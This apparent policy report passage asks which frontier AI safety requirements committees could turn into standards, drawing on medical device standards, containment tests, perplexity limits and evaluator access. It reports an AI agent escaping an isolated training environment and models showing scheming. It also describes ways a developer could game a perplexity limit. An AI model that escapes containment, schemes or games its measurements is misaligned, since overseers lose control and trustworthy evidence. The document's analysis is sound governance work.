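Its reports have no legal force, but they may gain some indirectly. California's SB 53 refers to practices the industry agrees on, and the EU code defines "best practice" as what providers of the most advanced models accept as best. If six of the largest developers agree on a practice, they can therefore help determine what both texts mean. The EU code often requires companies to go beyond best practice to the state of the art, which is a partial safeguard that SB 53 lacks.

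## Which frontier AI requirements could be written as standards

Company practices can fill out California's law and the EU code because few formal standards for frontier AI exist. Whether a committee could write them depends on the requirement. The device standards suggest five questions to ask about each one:

- Do specialists agree on a definition? Device makers and the Commission argued for years over what "as far as possible" meant.
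- Can different laboratories repeat the test? The limit on leakage current works because IEC 60601-1 also specifies the measuring circuit.
- Is there a record of failures to learn from? Without one, a committee has to guess which rules would prevent harm.
- Does anyone have the authority to set the limit? The committee behind ISO 14971 left it to manufacturers.
- Will the text stay useful for one revision cycle? An ISO committee can wait five years before it reviews a new standard.

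British government guidance advises developers to base risk thresholds on "specific, testable observations", so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached a threshold (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*).

The table applies the five questions to eight requirements.

| Requirement | Agreed definition | Repeatable test | Record of failures | Authority to set a limit | Likely to last | Could a committee write it? |
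|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Mostly | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Mostly | Yes |
| Incident report format | Mostly | Yes | Small but growing | Yes, for deadlines | Yes | Yes |
| Containment during testing | Yes | For known escape routes | Small but public | Unclear for research | Yes | Yes, as a minimum |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | Partly | Long, from other kinds of computing | Yes | Partly | Yes, except against states |
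| Evaluation procedure | Partly | If the set-up is fixed | Little | Not needed | The method, but not the questions | The method |
| Capability threshold | Partly | Partly | Little | Not used so far | No | The scale, but not the limit |
| Adequacy of safeguards | No | For known attacks | Some | Not used so far | No | Only the form of the argument |
| Condition for stopping training or release | No | No | Little | Only governments | No | No |

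### Words, reports, containment and security

Much of the vocabulary already exists. ISO/IEC 22989 defines general AI terms, and ISO's list of risk terms is available for free. But some words have two official meanings. Risk, for example, can be defined in terms of an organisation's objectives or in terms of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to the definition based on harm because its subject is safety. A standards committee should do the same. It should wait before defining terms like "scheming", since researchers still disagree about what behaviour would count.

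A common format for incident reports would be more useful, and a committee could write one now. The EU code, California and New York have different deadlines, so a company may have to describe the same incident several times. A standard could require the same facts each time: the model's version, the task it was doing, the systems it reached, what triggered the failure, and how long it took people to notice. The trigger matters because Wallace and Kuhn's most useful result on device recalls came from the minority of cases whose records included it. A format cannot make companies report incidents, and those with the most incidents on file may be the ones that report most honestly.

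Containment, which means keeping a model inside the computer system where its developer is testing it, has become a practical problem. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, besides the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated training environment, and that in September the company paused training and testing of its most capable models.

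A requirement to restrict a model's network connections during testing could have a numerical limit, because hardly anyone would defend letting the model break into a stranger's computers. The standard could list the permitted addresses and set the limit for connections to any others at zero. An assessor could run a program inside the test environment that tries to reach thousands of unlisted addresses, and check at the outer boundary whether any connection got through. Two assessors who run this test should get the same result.

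The committee could also copy IEC 62304's assumption that software will fail. A containment standard would assume that the model will try to escape, regardless of the developer's evidence that it is well behaved.

Such a test covers only the escape routes the assessor thought of, and a capable model may find a flaw that nobody knew about. Some evaluations also need internet access. The standard would therefore be a minimum, but a developer would have no good excuse for failing it. The standard's legal force in Europe is uncertain because the AI Act's research exemption may cover tests before release.

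Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes five security levels that the research organisation RAND defined for protecting weights. Level three would probably stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees, but no company had reached it when Belfield wrote.

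A committee could turn the lower levels into requirements, since banks and software companies have decades of experience defending against theft. It would also have to standardise the test by fixing the hired attackers' budget, time and starting access, because one team may get in after three weeks while another gives up after two. The top two levels concern attacks by states. Belfield expects companies to need help from intelligence services to reach them, and an international committee is poorly suited to discussing what those services know.

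A description of the attacker should stay current longer than a list of defences, but it can also become outdated. If AI lets two amateurs match the ten professionals described in the EU code, the code's description of outside attackers will cover far more people than intended.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. ARC Prize verified the perfect score, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

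If a rule required extra safeguards for any model that scored at least 85% on such a test, Astra would need them under the set-up where it scored 100% but not under the one where it scored 70.3%. The ranking can change too, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up, which is between Astra's two scores.

A test-method standard could specify which tools the model may use, what it can remember between attempts, how many attempts it gets and how much computing power it may use. It should also account for chance. If a model's true success rate is 30%, a laboratory that runs 100 attempts will usually record between 21 and 39 successes. With 1,000 attempts, the result will usually be within three percentage points of the true rate.

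A uniform set-up may understate what a model can do, though, because someone who wants to misuse the model will adapt the tools to it, as happened in the November test. The standard should therefore require a second test in which skilled people try to get the best result they can, with a record of the time and money they spend. Its score would be harder to repeat but a better measure of the danger. The EU code similarly requires a margin for better tools and more skilled users.

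The questions themselves do not belong in the standard, because they go out of date too quickly. ISO's minimum waiting periods for a proposal, a committee draft and a draft international standard add up to 32 weeks. If a committee had proposed the test as a standard on the day it launched, ballots and comment periods could have taken up almost all the time before Astra's perfect score. A regulator could instead keep a list of current tests, much as the FDA updates its list of recognised standards about every six months.

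Even a repeatable score needs interpreting. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that small changes to a prompt can alter results significantly, and that the British government's AI institute does not think evaluations can certify a system as safe. It also cites a researcher called Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is easier than helping a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts with such a task.

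### Breaking a dangerous capability into steps

Developers' safety policies set capability thresholds at which models need stronger protection. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects criticisms of these thresholds. For example, observers could reasonably disagree about when a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase from OpenAI's 2023 policy.

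Pistillo proposes that standards bodies write a list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Developers could agree on a first version through the Frontier Model Forum, and ISO, IEC or national bodies could then turn it into a standard. Companies and lawmakers would refer to the list in their policies and laws instead of inventing their own terms.

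Measuring the smaller skills could give an earlier warning. Suppose, for example, that breaking into a company's network takes four independent steps, and a model succeeds at each of them half the time. It would complete the whole attack in one attempt out of 16, or about 6%. If an update raised its success at each step to 80%, it would complete the attack 41% of the time. Measuring each step can reveal improvement that may barely show in the rate of complete attacks until late.

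This method is weak because it assumes that every step is necessary. A model that cannot write its own attack program might buy one or ask another model to write it. The list would then give false reassurance, as a risk analysis does when it leaves out a hazard. A committee could still write the list and the tests for each step if it revised them often. The point on that scale at which a developer must add safeguards is a separate decision, which the companies now make themselves.

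### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI proposed a more exact measure in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use the results to inform shared safety standards. He suggested common limits that developers would promise not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI well enough.

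Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model divides the text into pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

For four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge amount of text.

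This definition is much less open to dispute than "meaningfully improved assistance", but two laboratories could still get different results. If two models give the same short passage a total probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰, but one divides the passage into 30 tokens and the other into 20, their perplexities are 4 and 8 respectively. A standard could remove this difference by requiring laboratories to divide the log probability by the number of characters instead of tokens.

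The choice of text also matters. OpenAI measured 13 of its models on material from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*), and the sample was small (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Both problems are solvable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*) think an independent organisation could fairly easily prepare one set of texts for all developers. A committee could therefore write a good test method for perplexity.

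Using loss as a limit is much harder to justify. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it this way in his 4 December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, describes the drawbacks.

The most serious drawback is that loss does not reflect what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The table gives four OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's overall measure of capability.

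| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz points out that, in OpenAI's data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. A developer could have stayed within a perplexity limit for that whole period while its models improved greatly.

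Kaplan also thinks a developer could very easily make its score worse without making the model weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives a probability of zero to any token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, or be unable to say whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

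The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to check whether a protective measure creates a new hazard, and a limit on pretraining might create one.

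A limit could also become outdated within months. According to Cotra and Denain, loss on OpenAI's test fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Suppose the developers agreed on a limit 0.1 below the loss of today's best model. At the old rate they would have taken four and a half years to reach it, which is enough time for a committee to discuss the next limit, but at the new rate they would take less than eight months.

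Nobody knows where to set the first limit, either. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported Pachocki's idea on 30 November, but Constantin reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

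Despite these objections, Larsen and colleagues, who want AI development to slow down, would accept a perplexity limit as a start if a reasonable outsider judged compliance. They expect people to notice the worst cheating and amend the rule, and they point out that a numerical limit is harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. They worry most that developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could catch up quickly once the limit was lifted.

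Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also wants more attention to monitoring and to AI's share of development work. These measures are more directly related to the danger than perplexity is, but they are harder to define. Two laboratories can calculate the same loss, but they would have to agree on what counts as AI doing research before they could measure it.

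### Good enough safeguards, and when to stop

Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and training that makes a model refuse them. Whether they are adequate depends on the people trying to defeat them. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a model to help with a weapon and all of them fail. If later attackers behave like the testers, their success rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But an attacker may find a method that works every time and post it online. An infusion pump does not face this problem in ordinary use, because nurses are not searching for its faults.

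A committee could standardise how testers attack a safeguard and what they report. It could also standardise the parts of a safety case, which the FDA already requests for infusion pumps, but not how strong the case's argument must be. Pistillo wants developers to write a safety case at set stages of a model's development and to update their safeguards according to how convincing it is.

The condition for stopping training or withholding a release is the requirement least suitable for a committee to set, because experts do not agree even roughly on the numbers. In the proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation would begin at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations of training computation, a 10,000-fold range. One proposal would ban all models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, only two and a half times the level at which the EU starts to apply its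 strictest duties.

There is also disagreement about who has to prove what. Righetti's approach assumes that governments will need convincing evidence of danger before they intervene. Miotti and Wasil, whose proposals are also in the review, think developers should have to provide evidence of safety. When tests are inconclusive, as they often are, a developer can continue under the first rule but must stop under the second. Better measurement can reduce the number of inconclusive cases, but someone still has to choose the rule for the rest. For medical devices, legislators chose the second rule by requiring manufacturers to show that a device was safe before selling it.

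OpenAI's leaders say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. The US government has so far left most of that decision to the companies. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump published an accord on AI safety signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "police yourselves". OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies had agreed in the accord to establish standards and best practices.

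### Should committees start now?

One reason to start writing standards is that other industries have already solved parts of the problem. In 2025, Ziosi and others compared frontier AI with healthcare and other sectors to find where those sectors have mature standards and AI has gaps. Incident reporting is an obvious candidate for a standard because a developer can record which version of a model failed without a theory of machine intelligence.

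Another reason for a common scale is that companies are already making commitments that outsiders cannot check. Pistillo notes that 16 companies promised in 2024 to define thresholds for unacceptable risk, and that the existing policies differ too much to compare. NIST listed methods for measuring AI among the subjects "urgently needed and ready for standardization". A common scale would at least show which developers were more cautious, even if each chose its own limit.

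*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the best reasons for caution. Ziosi and colleagues find that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form. Most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and assume a system with a narrow use, but a frontier model's capabilities depend on its prompts, tools and surrounding software. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

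A premature standard could do harm. If a committee approved a weak test for deception, a developer could pass it, advertise the result and stop looking for deception. The test might then stay in force for years, because companies that had built their procedures around it would resist changing it. Pistillo gives an example of how quickly a safety document can become outdated. OpenAI published its safety policy in December 2023, and within about a year its newer models had shown scheming, a dangerous capability that the policy did not cover.

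Ziosi and colleagues name standards bodies among those who could help with the open problems, which they divide into three groups: questions where science has no agreed answer, conflicts between AI practice and established risk management, and good practices that companies fail to follow. This division is useful for deciding what to give a committee. A committee cannot determine by negotiation whether a model is deceiving its testers, so that question needs research. But a committee is well suited to reconciling two definitions of risk. Where companies already know what to do and do not do it, inspection is needed more than another standard.

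Temporary documents could reduce the risk of standardizing a bad method too early. A Publicly Available Specification lapses after six years at most, and a committee could set a much shorter limit for an AI test. The experience with IEC 62304 is a reason to set the expiry date at the start, because a committee that cannot agree on a replacement tends to leave the old text in force.

### Secrecy and competition law

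An AI standard cannot safely print its test questions the way a medical device standard can print its measuring circuit. Publishing the circuit doesn't make the measurement easier to cheat, but developers might train on published questions, even by accident. A detailed test for weapons knowledge could also help someone build a weapon. The standard would have to describe how to write and score the questions, and leave the questions with laboratories that keep them secret.

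Companies also have commercial secrets. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's losses gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, but OpenAI published them because it thought shared safety measures were more urgent. A standards committee cannot count on its members to make the same choice. They may be most reluctant to share the most useful details, such as how someone got past their safeguards.

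Competition law is another obstacle. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

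The antitrust risk is probably small when competitors agree on how to measure perplexity, if outsiders can take part and anyone can read the resulting standard. The risk is greater when they agree not to train a model beyond a certain score, because that restricts what they can sell. This is a practical reason for a government to set the limit, besides the argument that companies should not decide how much risk other people bear.

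### Dividing the work

In the most promising arrangement, committees write the test methods, regulators choose the limits, and evaluators inside the companies check the results. For containment, for example, a committee could specify how to test the boundary of a training environment, and the EU's AI Office could require that no unlisted connection get through. An evaluator would then run the test on a day the developer did not choose and report the result to the office.

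The two kinds of text could then change at different speeds. A method for counting connections might last ten years. Limits on capability or computation need to change much more often, and one proposal in the review by Scholefield and colleagues would revise computation thresholds as often as every couple of months. No ISO committee could revise a standard that often, but a regulator with the right powers might be able to update the limits.

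Outside evaluators have already begun work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promised them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and said they would verify safety practices and report incidents. In October 2026 the company announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had received such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

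Placing evaluators inside a company for months addresses one weakness of the breast implant audits, which relied on what the manufacturer chose to show. Evaluators who work there that long are more likely to notice that the company's records do not match what it does. However, they are there because the company invited them. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't order anyone to stop training.

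Evaluators also have no common test methods, so two of them could study the same safeguards carefully and reach opposite conclusions. Shared methods would help, and the companies could find out how much by giving two teams the same model and comparing their reports before anyone relied on them.

Regulators have the hardest part of this arrangement and have done the least. The AI Office sees every company's thresholds but has not set its own, and California enforces whatever framework a developer publishes. If this continues, better test methods will mainly give the public a more precise measure of how far each company has exceeded a limit that it chose and can change.
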